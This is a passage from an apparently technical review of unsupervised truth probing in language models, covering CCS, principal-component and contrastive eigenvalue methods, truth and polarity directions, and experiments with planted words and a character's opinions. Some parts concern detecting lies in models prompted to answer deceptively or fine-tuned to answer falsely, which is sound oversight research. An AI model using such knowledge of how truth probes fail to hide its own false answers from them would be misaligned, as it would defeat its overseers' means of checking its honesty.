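Later layers transform the changed activation in nonlinear ways, and the effect can then spread from one direction to the other. In a study of how models refuse harmful requests, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, observed this between two orthogonal directions. They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if, at every layer considered,

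$$\cos(x, \lambda) = \cos(x_{\text{without } \mu}, \lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x, \mu) = \cos(x_{\text{without } \lambda}, \mu)$$

Here $x_{\text{without } \mu}$ is the activation at that layer when $\mu$ has been absent from the start. In words, removing either direction must not change how strongly the other one appears anywhere later in the model. Yu and colleagues adapted this study's method to find up to five orthogonal directions that switch a model's "Yes" and "No", but they did not test whether the directions are independent in this sense, so all of them could act through the same mechanism.

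A probe and the model can also rely on different features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of Gemma-2-9B, which was told to answer deceptively, into features. The researchers ranked these features by how closely they align with a truth probe, and separately by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. Removing 16 shared features changed 13% of the model's answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

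In similar steering tests by Ying and colleagues, directions specific to one domain raised the model's confidence in correct answers, while the direction that was accurate in every domain slightly lowered it.

Intervention can therefore distinguish between probes that always give the same answers. If later layers of the model in the 20-copy example used only the first coordinate, only removing that coordinate would change the model's output. The coordinates would still count as one feature for Burns's purposes, since he wants to know what the model represents as true. Someone who wants to make a model more truthful would have to distinguish the first coordinate from the others.

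### Whether the twenty probes meet the consistency conditions

It is also unclear whether the 20 probes qualify as candidates for grouping. If a truth-like feature is one that meets the consistency conditions, its probe should have a low CCS loss on questions it was not trained on.

A natural standard is the loss of a probe that ignores its input and always outputs the same probability $p$. With $p^+ = p^- = p$, the consistency term is $[p - (1 - p)]^2$ and the confidence term is $p^2$, so the loss is

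$$L(p) = p^2 + (2p - 1)^2 = 5p^2 - 4p + 1$$

The slope, $10p - 4$, is zero at $p = 0.4$, where the loss is $0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2$. A footnote in Roger's post misprints the second term as $(2p^2 - 1)^2$, which would give a minimum of 0.44 at $p = 0.61$, but it correctly states the minimum as 0.2 at $p = 0.4$. Farquhar and colleagues note that outputs of 0.4 and 0.6 are equally good under the symmetric loss.

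The trained CCS probes that Roger tested on held-out questions sometimes did worse than this, because they classified both halves of a pair as true, or both as false, with high confidence. The probability was usually closer to 0 or 1 for the half they classified correctly, so the answer was still correct. For example, probabilities of 0.99 for a correct "Yes" and 0.8 for the "No" give the answer "Yes" and a loss of 1.26. If 15% of pairs looked like this and the rest had a loss of 0.01, the average would reach 0.2 even though every answer was correct.

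An illustration in the original CCS paper had made the results look better, with most probabilities consistent. Burns confirmed that it showed the training questions and promised to say so in the paper. But he did not think the difference between training and test questions was essential, because CCS needs no labels and researchers can always include the questions they care about in the training set. He also considered accuracy quite a bit more important than loss.

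This is reasonable for someone who wants correct answers, but it does not work for counting features. A linear probe can fit almost any labeling of a small training set, so if that set included the difficult questions, almost any labeling of them would look consistent. Accuracy also cannot be the test of a truth-like feature, because it would exclude consistent features that differ from truth, which are the ones that make the choice difficult.

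Roger says the 20 probes from his recursive search have low loss and high accuracy, but he reports only their accuracy. Given what he found for ordinary CCS probes, some of the 20 may have higher loss than a constant guess on held-out pairs. The probes are accurate linear classifiers, but it is still unclear whether they are truth-like.

### A procedure for counting

These results suggest counting distinct sets of answers, in roughly the following way:

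1. Collect candidates with several seeds and several methods. In a recursive search, remove $\Sigma v$ after each round, so that the next probe cannot return a copy of the last one. Keep inaccurate probes.
2. Discard candidates whose loss on held-out pairs is not clearly below 0.2. Use many more training pairs than the activations have dimensions.
3. Record every candidate's answer to every question in a large and varied set. Include negated statements, obscure facts, and questions on which truth and its likely rivals differ. These questions need no labels.
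4. Reverse the answers of any probe that disagrees with the others on most questions, since a probe and its negation are one candidate. Then group the probes by how often they agree. For comparison, train the same probe on different halves of the data and measure how much disagreement noise alone produces.
5. Look at which probes dissent. With one feature and noise, the dissenters change from question to question. With two features, the same probes line up on the same sides whenever a question divides them.
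6. If the aim is to change the model's behavior, test the groups for representational independence as well.

The size of the question set limits which differences this test can detect. If two features differ on 0.5% of questions, there is a 13% chance that they agree on every question in a set of 400. Reports of the count should therefore state the number and kind of questions, because a more varied set can split a group of probes but never merge two groups.

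The same comparison reduces the number of trusted labels needed to decide between two groups. If the groups disagree on 1% of questions, a randomly chosen label helps only one time in a hundred. Once the researchers have compared the groups' answers, they can use their labels on the questions where the groups disagree.

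## Counting with principal components and eigenvalues

A recursive search has to train a new probe for every direction on its list. A spectral method gets the whole list from one calculation. It collects the data in a square matrix $S$ and finds the eigenvectors of $S$, which are the directions $v$ that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning:

$$S v = \lambda v$$

The factor $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. If $S$ is the sum of the products $d_i d_i^\top$ over all pair differences, the eigenvalue of a unit eigenvector $v$ is $\sum_i (v \cdot d_i)^2$, which measures how much the differences vary along $v$. The first eigenvector has the largest such sum of any direction, the second has the largest among directions orthogonal to the first, and so on. Apart from signs and exact ties, the same data always give the same ranked list, so the result doesn't depend on a random seed. CRC-TPC uses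 only the first eigenvector.

Such a list also avoids the duplicates that recursive CCS can produce. In the earlier example, 20 coordinates each held a noisy copy of the same fact, and a recursive search could return 20 accurate probes. The covariance matrix of that example has one eigenvalue of 20.25, along the direction that weights all coordinates equally. The other 19 eigenvalues are all 0.25, and no probe along their directions can beat chance. Principal components avoid the duplicates because they are uncorrelated as well as orthogonal. If $v$ is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then $\Sigma v$ is a multiple of $v$, so removing $v$ also removes its correlated copies.

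### How much the top component recovers

In 2023, a researcher argued on an online forum that the contrast pairs account for almost all of CCS's accuracy and that the consistency loss adds little. The researcher cited results from the original CCS paper for two methods that use only the pair differences. These were CRC-TPC and bimodal salience search, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two clusters. They scored 69.2% and 69.8%, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

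Burns and colleagues now give slightly higher accuracies for the two methods, 70.1% and 70.2%. Dividing these by CCS's accuracy makes the methods look closer to CCS than they are, because guessing already gets 50%. Both methods keep about 95% of CCS's advantage over guessing. The differences are larger on some individual models. On RoBERTa, CRC-TPC scored 65.7% and CCS 62.1%, while on T0, which the average leaves out, CRC-TPC scored 65.3% and CCS 77.6%.

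The researcher suspected that even the small remaining gap might come from the constant $b$, which CCS has and the other two methods lack. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the constant cancels when CCS compares the two halves of a pair, so it could matter only by changing which weights training finds.

CRC-TPC does so well because variance contains a version of both CCS loss terms, as a team at EleutherAI showed. Let $a$ and $b$ now stand for the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction, after subtracting the averages. The variance of their difference is

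$$E[(a-b)^2] = \underbrace{E[a^2] + E[b^2]}_{\text{confidence}} \; \underbrace{-\,2E[ab]}_{\text{consistency}}$$

where $E$ is the average over all pairs. The first part is large when the scores are far from zero, and the second is large when the two halves have opposite signs. If the halves score 1 and −1, each part contributes 2, for a total of 4. If both score 1, the parts cancel and the total is 0.

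But a direction can also get a high total from the first part alone. If the two halves vary widely and independently, $E[ab]$ is zero and the variance of the difference is still large. The top component may then have nothing to do with the contrast.

### A matrix that contains only the contrast

Schouten and Bloem remove this weakness by comparing variances. When the two halves of a pair have opposite scores, adding the halves cancels the scores and subtracting them makes the scores larger. They therefore look for directions along which the variance shrinks under addition and grows under subtraction, relative to the variance of the original activations.

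Their derivation is short. For one direction and one pair:

1. The halves contribute $a^2 + b^2$ to the original variance.
2. Their sum contributes $(a+b)^2$, which is larger by $2ab$.
3. Their difference contributes $(a-b)^2$, which is larger by $-2ab$.
4. The fall in variance under addition therefore always equals the rise under subtraction, and both problems have the same solutions.

In matrix form, let $X^+$ and $X^-$ hold the centered activations of the "Yes" and "No" texts, with one row per question. The contrastive eigenproblem is

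$$M v = \lambda v, \qquad M = -\left(X^{+\top}X^- + X^{-\top}X^+\right)$$

and the eigenvalue of a unit vector $v$ is $-2\sum_i a_i b_i$. It is positive if the halves mostly fall on opposite sides and negative if they mostly fall on the same side.

Here is an invented example with three directions, giving averages per pair:

| Direction | Typical scores | Original variance | Variance of the sum | Variance of the difference | Contrast, $-2ab$ |
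|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 and −1, or −1 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Topic of the question | 3 and 3, or −3 and −3 | 18 | 36 | 0 | −18 |
| Unrelated variation | 3 or −3, independently | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

CRC-TPC ranks directions by the variance of the difference, so it would rank the unrelated variation (18) above truth (4). The eigenproblem ranks them by the last column, where truth comes first.

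This fits what Schouten and Bloem found when they read activations at the full stop. CRC-TPC did little better than guessing on comparisons and product reviews, as it had on cities. The eigenproblem's first direction scored 93%, 93% and 99% on these three datasets. Schouten and Bloem think CRC-TPC failed because it picked directions of high overall variance. The eigenproblem matches CCS almost exactly on the datasets where CCS is reliable, and usually scores between CCS's best and worst runs where CCS depends on the seed.

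The eigenproblem still favors strong features, since doubling all scores along a direction quadruples $-2ab$. Schouten and Bloem also tried a version that uses the ratio of the variances instead of the difference between them. In this version, truth gets the highest possible ratio, 2, however weak it is. But this version is more likely to overfit. If the number of training pairs is less than about half the number of dimensions, there is usually a direction that gives the two halves of every pair exactly opposite scores, for almost any choice of which half of each pair scores positive. Many meaningless directions would then tie for first place. In practice the two versions had similar accuracies, and they used the first for the rest of their experiments.

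### Where truth appears in the ranking

If a spectral list contains truth, its position shows how many candidates a person would have to examine to find it. Schouten and Bloem measured the accuracy of each of the first five principal components of the pair differences, which is the list that CRC-TPC begins. These are the percentages for some of their datasets:

| Dataset and token | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
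|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| amazon, answer word | 94 | 47 | 51 | 50 | 54 |
| amazon, full stop | 53 | 92 | 49 | 54 | 50 |
| cities, answer word | 99 | 63 | 55 | 41 | 55 |
| cities, full stop | 51 | 97 | 58 | 46 | 59 |
| comparisons, answer word | 100 | 47 | 53 | 45 | 57 |
| comparisons, full stop | 56 | 52 | 56 | 94 | 55 |
| snli, answer word | 77 | 59 | 77 | 60 | 56 |
| copa, answer word | 54 | 71 | 52 | 60 | 50 |
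| rte, answer word | 49 | 68 | 60 | 53 | 58 |

In most rows, one component is accurate and the other four are close to chance. Recursive CCS, by contrast, found 20 successive accurate directions. The component result supports Burns's view that accurate probes on easy datasets are mostly versions of one feature.

The most accurate component is also usually near the top. Excluding copa and rte, on which CCS does little better than chance, leaves seven datasets with two tokens each, or 14 lists of five components. The most accurate component is the first in 11 lists (counting one tie), the second in two, and the fourth in one. Choosing one of five components and its sign takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, just above Burns's guess of 1 to 3.

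But CRC-TPC as published always takes the first component, so it fails on the three lists where truth ranks lower, even though the model contains the information. For the same comparison statements, truth ranks first at the answer word but fourth at the full stop after it.

The snli row, on whether one sentence follows from another, has two components with 77% accuracy. They are uncorrelated across the training pairs, so they are not duplicates. They could be two different features that each track the right answer fairly well, or the model could have a single truth direction between them, with each component picking up part of it. A probe that adds the two scores would help decide between these explanations. If there is a single direction, this probe should be clearly more accurate than either component, although two features with separate errors could also produce some improvement.

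### Steep and flat spectra

Schouten and Bloem propose using the eigenvalues of the contrastive problem (its spectrum) to check whether a dataset isolates one feature. Unlike accuracies, eigenvalues can be computed without labels. If only one property flips between the two halves of each pair, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, but if several properties flip, several eigenvalues should be large.

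They plotted the ten largest eigenvalues for each dataset, using the answer word. The spectrum for amazon is steep, with the first eigenvalue clearly larger than the rest. The spectrum for copa is somewhat flatter, with two eigenvalues that stand out, and the one for snli is flatter still. CCS results vary from seed to seed on the datasets with flatter spectra.

A simple calculation shows why the two should go together. A direction halfway between two eigenvectors has a value halfway between their eigenvalues. With eigenvalues of 10 and 2, that value is 6, so training should move strongly toward the first eigenvector. With eigenvalues of 10 and 9, it is 9.5, and a run can stop almost anywhere between the two eigenvectors with a value close to the maximum. This is only an approximation because CCS minimizes a different loss, but its confidence term also rewards large scores of opposite sign.

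A flat spectrum can also mean that the model represents no contrast. With random activations, some directions will separate the halves slightly by chance, and their eigenvalues will fall off gradually. The eigenvalues alone don't distinguish many weak features from none, so it's also necessary to check what the directions respond to.

### Sentiment ahead of truth

Schouten and Bloem did this for copa, a dataset of questions about causes and effects. In a typical prompt, a host serves dinner to his guests, and the two possible effects are that the guests were gracious or that they went hungry. One half of the contrast pair ends in "choice 1" and the other in "choice 2". CCS and the first eigenvector both do little better than guessing on copa.

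To find out what the first eigenvector represents, they looked at the pairs with the most extreme scores:

| Event | Choice with the high score | Choice with the low score |
|---|---|---|
| The host served dinner to his guests | His guests went hungry (3.2) | His guests were gracious (−2.3) |
| A man cut in front of me in the long line | I confronted him (2.3) | I smiled at him (−2.9) |
| The scientist conducted an experiment | She fabricated her data (3.9) | She validated her theory (−2.9) |
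| The smoke alarm went off | I burnt my dinner (3.1) | I lit a candle (−2.2) |

The more unpleasant choice gets the high score each time, whether or not it is correct. Burning dinner is correct because it is the more likely cause of a smoke alarm, but a fabricated result is incorrect because it is not the more likely outcome of an experiment. The first eigenvector therefore appears to track sentiment. Sentiment satisfies the consistency condition wherever one choice is nicer than the other, because changing the answer from "choice 1" to "choice 2" then reverses the sentiment.

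The second eigenvector predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs, so it seems to track truth or something close to it. The first and second eigenvectors are orthogonal and give very different answers, so judged by how often their answers agree, they count as two separate features.

This identification is informal, since Schouten and Bloem read examples and did not test the direction against sentiment labels. Still, reading examples takes little effort and can shorten the list of candidates. Sentiment is easy to recognize, so someone who saw these pairs could reject the first candidate without knowing any of the correct answers. A direction that tracked what most people believe would be much harder to recognize, because its extreme examples would mostly look like true and false statements.

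Copa also shows that a large eigenvalue does not require consistency on every question. The dinner pair contributes $-2 \times 3.23 \times (-2.25) = 14.5$ to the first eigenvalue. For a prompt about pressing the gas pedal, where neither choice is pleasant or unpleasant, the scores are 0.04 and 0.33, which have the same sign and contribute −0.03. One emotional question can outweigh hundreds of neutral ones whose two scores have the same sign. Since an eigenvalue measures total strength and a truth-like feature should flip sign on nearly all questions, the scores on individual pairs need checking too.

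### Truth and polarity

The best-studied case of two truth-related directions involves negation. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, showed that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace. One dimension is a general truth direction $t_G$. The other, $t_P$, depends on polarity, meaning whether the statement contains a negation such as "not". Their model of an activation $x$ is

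$$x = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is an average for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for true and −1 for false statements, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative and −1 for negated ones. Truth therefore moves affirmative statements along $t_G + t_P$ and negated ones along $t_G - t_P$.

Suppose $t_G$ has length 1, $t_P$ has length 1.5, and the two are orthogonal. A true affirmative statement is then at $(1, 1.5)$ and a false one at $(-1, -1.5)$, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements may learn the direction $(1, 1.5)$. A true negated statement is at $(1, -1.5)$ and scores $1 - 2.25 = -1.25$, while a false one scores 1.25, so the probe gets every negated statement wrong. This is how a probe can classify almost all statements of one kind correctly and almost all of the other kind incorrectly, as Vicidomini found in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A probe that uses only $t_G$ classifies both kinds correctly.

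Bürger and colleagues use labeled statements to find the two directions. Their summary of *Truth is Universal* reports that the resulting classifier detected 95% of lies in more realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for an ordinary labeled probe and 73% for CCS. They found the same structure in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma. It also appears in a newer model, Qwen3-32B. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a general truth direction fitted to that model, with an AUROC of 1.0 on affirmative statements and on negated ones.

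Schouten and Bloem recovered these directions with their eigenproblem. They wrote four versions of each statement about a city, and these versions differ in three properties:

| Statement | True? | True without the "not"? | Negated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome is in Italy | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Rome is in Japan | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Rome is not in Italy | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rome is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | 1 |

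The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements by whether the claim would be true without any "not", which is the property $\tau p$ that $t_P$ represents. The third separated negated statements from affirmative ones. Llama-2-7b thus has three orthogonal directions for truth and polarity, two of which involve truth.

The number three partly reflects how the researchers built the dataset. Any pattern across the four versions that sums to zero is a weighted sum of the three columns, so contrasts that are the same for every city can have at most three independent directions. The result shows that the model represents all three, but no spectrum of this dataset could have revealed a fourth of the same kind.

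The table also shows how to shorten the list. Changing the country flips the first two properties but not the third, while adding "not" flips the first and third but not the second. Only truth flips both times, so a search can exclude the other two without labels by requiring a direction to flip under both changes. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) adds to CCS the related requirement that a fact's representation stay consistent when its polarity is reversed.

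Even $t_G$ may not be a single feature. A reader of the authors' summary suggested that it might combine truth with other properties, such as the language of the text, and so fail on French statements. The authors conceded that they could not rule this out, although the direction had worked on new topics and statement types. Truth and falsehood also may not be opposite ends of one axis. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares directions for "is true" and "is false" across 16 models. Their cosine similarity was not close to −1, so the two directions span a small subspace rather than a line. CCS cannot find such a structure because it requires the probabilities of the two statements in a contrast pair to sum to one.

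### One axis for familiar facts

In work from July 2026, Vicidomini tested a single axis, the top principal component of the differences between matched true and false statements. It nearly matched a labeled probe on familiar facts but did much worse than the probe on a mixed set that included popular misconceptions. Adding the second and third components, or the axis's readings at every layer, improved the result by at most 0.02 and usually not at all. He concludes that truth is essentially one-dimensional for facts the model knows. If the labeled probe is linear, it also uses only one direction, so the gap on the mixed set doesn't show that truth takes up more dimensions there. The gap may only mean that the direction of greatest variance is not the best one for telling true from false.

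Vicidomini showed how that can happen by pooling eight kinds of facts, such as people's native languages and the continents that places belong to, and computing one axis for all of them in a Qwen model. The pooled axis had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the axis for continents alone, which pointed against the axes for languages. The continent facts dominated the first component because their differences were large and similar to each other, so the first component of a mixed dataset depends on the mixture.

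When he fitted a separate axis to each of 33 kinds of facts, the angles between the axes were similar across 14 models from six families. This similarity would be unlikely if the axes were just noisy estimates of a single truth direction. One axis may therefore be enough for one kind of familiar fact, but a broad set of questions needs several. However, all 14 models had fewer than four billion parameters, and larger models may use a more general direction.

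### Removing directions before the search

Other researchers use the same mathematics to get rid of unwanted directions. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, deal with properties that the two halves of a pair share, such as an irrelevant word added to both. As the "Banana" and "Shed" example showed, the model may combine such a word with the answer, creating a direction that satisfies the consistency condition. Their method has three steps:

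1. Average the two halves of each pair. Truth has opposite signs in the two halves and cancels, while shared properties remain.
2. Sort the pairs into clusters by these averages, which should put the "Banana" pairs in one cluster and the "Shed" pairs in another.
3. Center and rescale the "Yes" and "No" activations separately within each cluster, instead of across the whole dataset.

Suppose the combined direction gives "Yes" texts a score of 2 with "Banana" and −2 with "Shed". Across the whole dataset, the "Yes" texts average zero, so ordinary centering leaves their scores unchanged. Within the "Banana" cluster they average 2, and subtracting that average removes the direction. The truth direction remains as long as each cluster contains about as many correct "Yes" answers as correct "No" answers.

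On film reviews with random words added, this raised the accuracy on Mistral-7B from 51% to 81% for CRC-TPC and from 53% to 77% for CCS. A probe trained with labels scored 94%. The same method made no difference when the prompt asked the model to judge a claim by a different standard, because there was no shared distraction to remove.

The method assumes that the pair averages contain no information about the correct answer. Laurito and colleagues say that this seems to hold in practice but needs more study. The assumption could fail for film reviews, because both halves of a pair contain the same review, and whether that review is favorable determines the correct answer. If the clusters separated favorable from unfavorable reviews, all the correct answers within a cluster would be the same, and centering would remove truth along with the distractions.

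The EleutherAI team tried adding requirements to the matrix itself. Their method, VINC-S, published in 2024, takes the top eigenvector of a weighted sum:

$$\alpha A_{\text{variance}} + \beta A_{\text{invariance}} + \gamma A_{\text{consistency}} + \sigma A_{\text{supervision}}$$

The variance term favors large scores, and the consistency term favors opposite scores for the two halves. The invariance term penalizes directions that give paraphrases of a statement different scores, and the last term uses any available labels. When the variance and consistency terms have equal weight and the other two have zero weight, the method is the same as CRC-TPC.

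They tested it on models fine-tuned to answer truthfully when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. They trained the probes on Alice's easy questions and tested whether the probes could detect the truth on Bob's hard ones. Its best settings reached an average AUROC of 0.648 across all layers, compared with 0.611 for CRC-TPC and 0.63 for the mean-difference direction. They called the project's empirical work largely unsuccessful.

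Across all layers, the consistency term made the probes worse, while variance helped. This matters for spectral counts because the consistency term is, apart from the averaging over paraphrases, the matrix $M$ in Schouten and Bloem's eigenproblem. Their method recovers truth well on simple datasets, but these results give some reason to doubt that its top direction would still track truth in a model that has learned to answer falsely.

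### From a spectrum to a number

A spectral method always returns as many directions as the activations have dimensions, which is 4,096 for Llama-2-7b. Turning this list into a count of truth-like features involves some assumptions that don't come from the data.

The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix such as $M$ are orthogonal, or can be chosen to be when eigenvalues are equal. If a model represents two independent features of equal strength at an angle of 60 degrees, the eigenvectors lie along their sum and their difference, with eigenvalues in the ratio 3 to 1. Neither eigenvector then matches a feature, and the unequal eigenvalues make it look as if one feature dominates.

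Correlation has a similar effect even when the features are orthogonal. In the earlier example with two features $A$ and $B$, each of which matches the truth on 90% of questions, the eigenvectors are again the sum and the difference, with eigenvalues in the ratio 1.64 to 0.36. The difference again carries no information about truth. Testing the components one by one would therefore yield one good candidate and one useless one, although the model has two good features.

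All of Schouten and Bloem's spectra come from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that truth directions vary strongly from layer to layer, so one layer's spectrum may not represent the whole model.

Finally, someone has to decide which eigenvalues are large enough to count. Suppose the positive eigenvalues are 10, 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1. Several reasonable rules give different answers:

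| Rule | Number of features |
|---|---|
| Cut the list at the largest gap | 1 |
| Keep eigenvalues of at least half the largest | 2 |
| Divide the squared sum by the sum of squares | 3.6 |
| Keep eigenvalues of at least a tenth of the largest | 6 |

Shuffling the pairs could give a less arbitrary cutoff. If researchers match each "Yes" text with the "No" text of a different question and solve the eigenproblem again, any remaining contrast is due to chance. Repeating this many times would show how large an eigenvalue can get without a real contrast, and only larger eigenvalues would count.

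## Experiments that add words, opinions or characters to the prompt

The searches described so far use ordinary questions, where nobody knows in advance which other features a probe might find instead of truth. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues added a known alternative to the prompt, either a word or a character's opinion. They could then compare every probe's answers with both the correct answers and the planted ones. A probe that follows the planted feature gives different answers from one that follows truth, whereas the 20 probes from recursive CCS differ in direction but may all give the same answers.

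The main model was the text predictor Chinchilla. The researchers compared CCS, CRC-TPC and k-means, which sorts the differences between the two halves of each pair into two clusters. They trained each method with 50 seeds on a standard prompt and again on an altered one.

### "Banana" and "Shed"

Each standard pair of prompts showed the same film review, followed by a sentence calling its sentiment positive in one prompt and negative in the other. The altered prompts added one word at the end, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. Both prompts in a pair got the same word.

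All three methods were accurate on the standard prompt. With the extra words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50%. CRC-TPC and k-means sorted the reviews by the extra word instead. CCS results varied by seed. A substantial number of probes matched the extra word on every review, while many others matched it on only about half.

On DBpedia, a dataset of short texts to classify by topic, CRC-TPC and k-means mostly found the correct topic despite the extra word. The correct choice lay along the first principal component and the extra word along the second. CCS found the correct topic from some seeds and the extra word from others. One model and one dataset thus produced two candidates that agree on only about half of the questions. This is the lowest possible agreement, because a probe and its negation count as one candidate.

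Candidates this different are easy to tell apart with labels. A probe that follows the extra word has a 50% chance of being wrong on each question with a known answer, so ten such questions would rule out both that probe and its negation in all but about one case in 500.

Some of the film-review probes followed neither sentiment nor the extra word. Vikrant Varma, one of the paper's authors, told Filan (2024) that he wished he knew what their directions were. His team had looked at how such probes grouped the examples and found the groups hard to explain. He thought the CCS loss had many local minima (solutions that small changes to the probe cannot improve), so the result depended on where training started.

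A probe could get these scores, for example, by classifying sentiment correctly on every "Banana" review and incorrectly on every "Shed" review. It would match the sentiment half the time and the extra word half the time, so it would look random on both measures. Scoring the unexplained probes against this rule's labels would show whether any of them follow it.

Varma also recalled that the probes with lower loss followed the extra word rather than sentiment. If so, keeping the run with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, would have selected the wrong probe.

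### An opinion that Alice states

The second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert on the sentiment of film reviews and added, "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." Either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, followed the review. The question "What do you think?" came next, and the text ended with "I think it is positive" in one half of the pair and "I think it is negative" in the other.

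Farquhar and colleagues found that all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. This time, the CCS seeds did not split between the two features. The activations still contained the sentiment. In a plot of their first three principal components, the reviews formed two large groups according to Alice's opinion, and each group divided again by the review's sentiment. A method that searched for more than the most prominent feature might have found both.

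Mentioning Alice's opinion once was enough for probes to track it in Chinchilla and in T5-11B, a model from the original CCS experiments. T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, required about five mentions, and even then CCS probes trained from some random seeds did not track it. The same opinion can therefore go undetected or dominate the results, depending on how strongly the prompt states it.

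### An opinion that Alice only implies

The third experiment left Alice's answer to the final question out of the prompt, so the methods could not copy it from the text. The DBpedia prompt began with three solved examples, each a short text with two possible topics and Alice's choice. In the altered version, Alice answered correctly except when the text was about a company. The prompt described her as an anti-capitalist who wanted to avoid saying "Company", and two of the three examples showed her choosing the wrong topic for that reason. Half of the final questions were about companies and half were about thirteen other topics.

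The researchers used only the questions about other topics to decide which of each probe's two groups was the true one. Alice is right about those topics, so a probe that tracks her opinion and a probe that tracks truth both score well on them, but the two give opposite answers on companies. Almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's answers on companies, although they differed from the rest only in their random starting point. CRC-TPC and k-means mostly gave the correct topic.

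Repeated runs would easily reveal both candidates. If each seed is equally likely to find either one, ten seeds will all find the same one only about once in 500 attempts.

Choosing between the features for truth and Alice's opinion is harder than it was with the planted words. Alice is right about animals, films and albums, so labels for those cannot separate the two features, however many there are. A single label for a company would. But if companies stand for the questions people cannot answer, no trusted label can supply the one bit needed to choose. Burns faced the same problem with a feature for what humans would say.

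The effect also depends on the model. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL were accurate with either prompt. On T5-11B, the CCS probes seemed mostly to detect whether a text was about a company, regardless of the prompt.

### Whether the planted features are truth-like

A linear probe can follow the extra word and still have a low CCS loss only if the model represents the "exclusive or" of that word and the answer word along a separate direction. One of the paper's authors gave this explanation to a reader, who found it implausible and tried to disprove it on Llama-2-13B.

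The test used statements about cities. Half of them began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half of each group contained the word "not". Linear probes detected with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy whether a statement had exactly one of the two properties "begins with Alice" and "contains not", although a model has no obvious reason to represent this combination. They did the same for every other combination the reader tried. When the reader shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect the speaker and the "not" but no longer the combination, so the model must have learned something that produces it.

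Any yes/no property that a model combines with the answer word can satisfy the consistency condition, as truth does, so each one is a candidate truth-like feature. A model that combines each of ten properties with the answer word contains ten candidates. If it also combines several properties at once, the total can reach $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$.

Most of these combinations would probably be too weak for CCS to find. In the reader's data, "not" lay along the first principal component and the speaker along the third, but their combination was visible only from about the sixth. The author who replied expected combinations to be generally weaker than the features they combine, and thought models would compute few combinations of three or more features.

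The reply explains how a planted-word probe can have a low loss, but not whether the trained probes did. The paper's plots compare accuracies, so the main evidence on the losses is Varma's recollection. Until someone measures the losses on held-out pairs, it is unclear whether these probes are truth-like features or only stable classifiers.

### What the "opinion" probes detect

Farquhar and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not know whether their probes track a character's beliefs. In the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, a probe could give the same answers and satisfy the consistency condition without representing Alice, by checking whether two words match. If Alice thinks the review is "positive", the words match in the half of the pair that ends in "positive" and differ in the other half.

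Their prompts for other datasets have the same weakness, because Alice's opinion always uses the same word or phrase as the final answer. A prompt in which Alice "loved" or "hated" the film would help separate the two explanations. Matching words cannot explain the result of the anti-capitalist experiment, since Alice gives no answer to the final question.

Varma raised another possibility in the interview with Filan. The prompts encourage the model to continue in Alice's voice, so a probe that seems to detect her opinion may only detect the word the model is about to predict. The probe fails to find the truth either way, but which explanation is right greatly affects the number of candidates. A single feature for the next word could produce Alice's answers in one prompt and Bob's in another, whereas if the model represented each character's beliefs separately, every character would add a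 candidate.

A reader also criticized the use of Chinchilla, pointing out that it was trained only to predict human text, so it might represent the views of many human writers and have none of its own for a probe to find. One author broadly agreed that such models mostly simulate human-level speakers. He said that not testing models trained to act as agents was a significant limitation of the experiments, but he expected that those agent models would also represent the knowledge of simulated characters.

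Farquhar and colleagues also tried to find a character's beliefs without describing the character. They wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with certain mistaken beliefs, and tested whether CCS would find those beliefs. They report that CCS mostly produced inconsistent predictors with low accuracy. They list several possible reasons, including a bug, a model too weak to detect the pattern, and a false hypothesis. Most of the researchers still put the probability that CCS can find other speakers' beliefs at 90–95%, and one put it at 75%, but all were less confident than before the experiment.

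CCS can also fail when nobody has added a competing feature to the prompt. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2023 that it sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has identified truth. Their finding is further evidence that CCS can learn features other than truth, but it provides little evidence about whether those features represent characters' beliefs. Most people are right about most everyday facts, so a feature that represented someone's beliefs would normally correlate with truth.

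### How many speakers a model represents

The argument for many belief-like features is that many different kinds of people write text. In December 2022, the researcher R. Huben argued that a model good at role-play would capture much of the diversity of human opinion. Huben thought there could be hundreds of truth-like features, not the handful Burns expected, with one for each political or religious outlook. These features would disagree in complicated ways, and a majority vote among them might be wrong. He allowed that the model's own knowledge might give a stronger signal than the rest, and wanted this tested.

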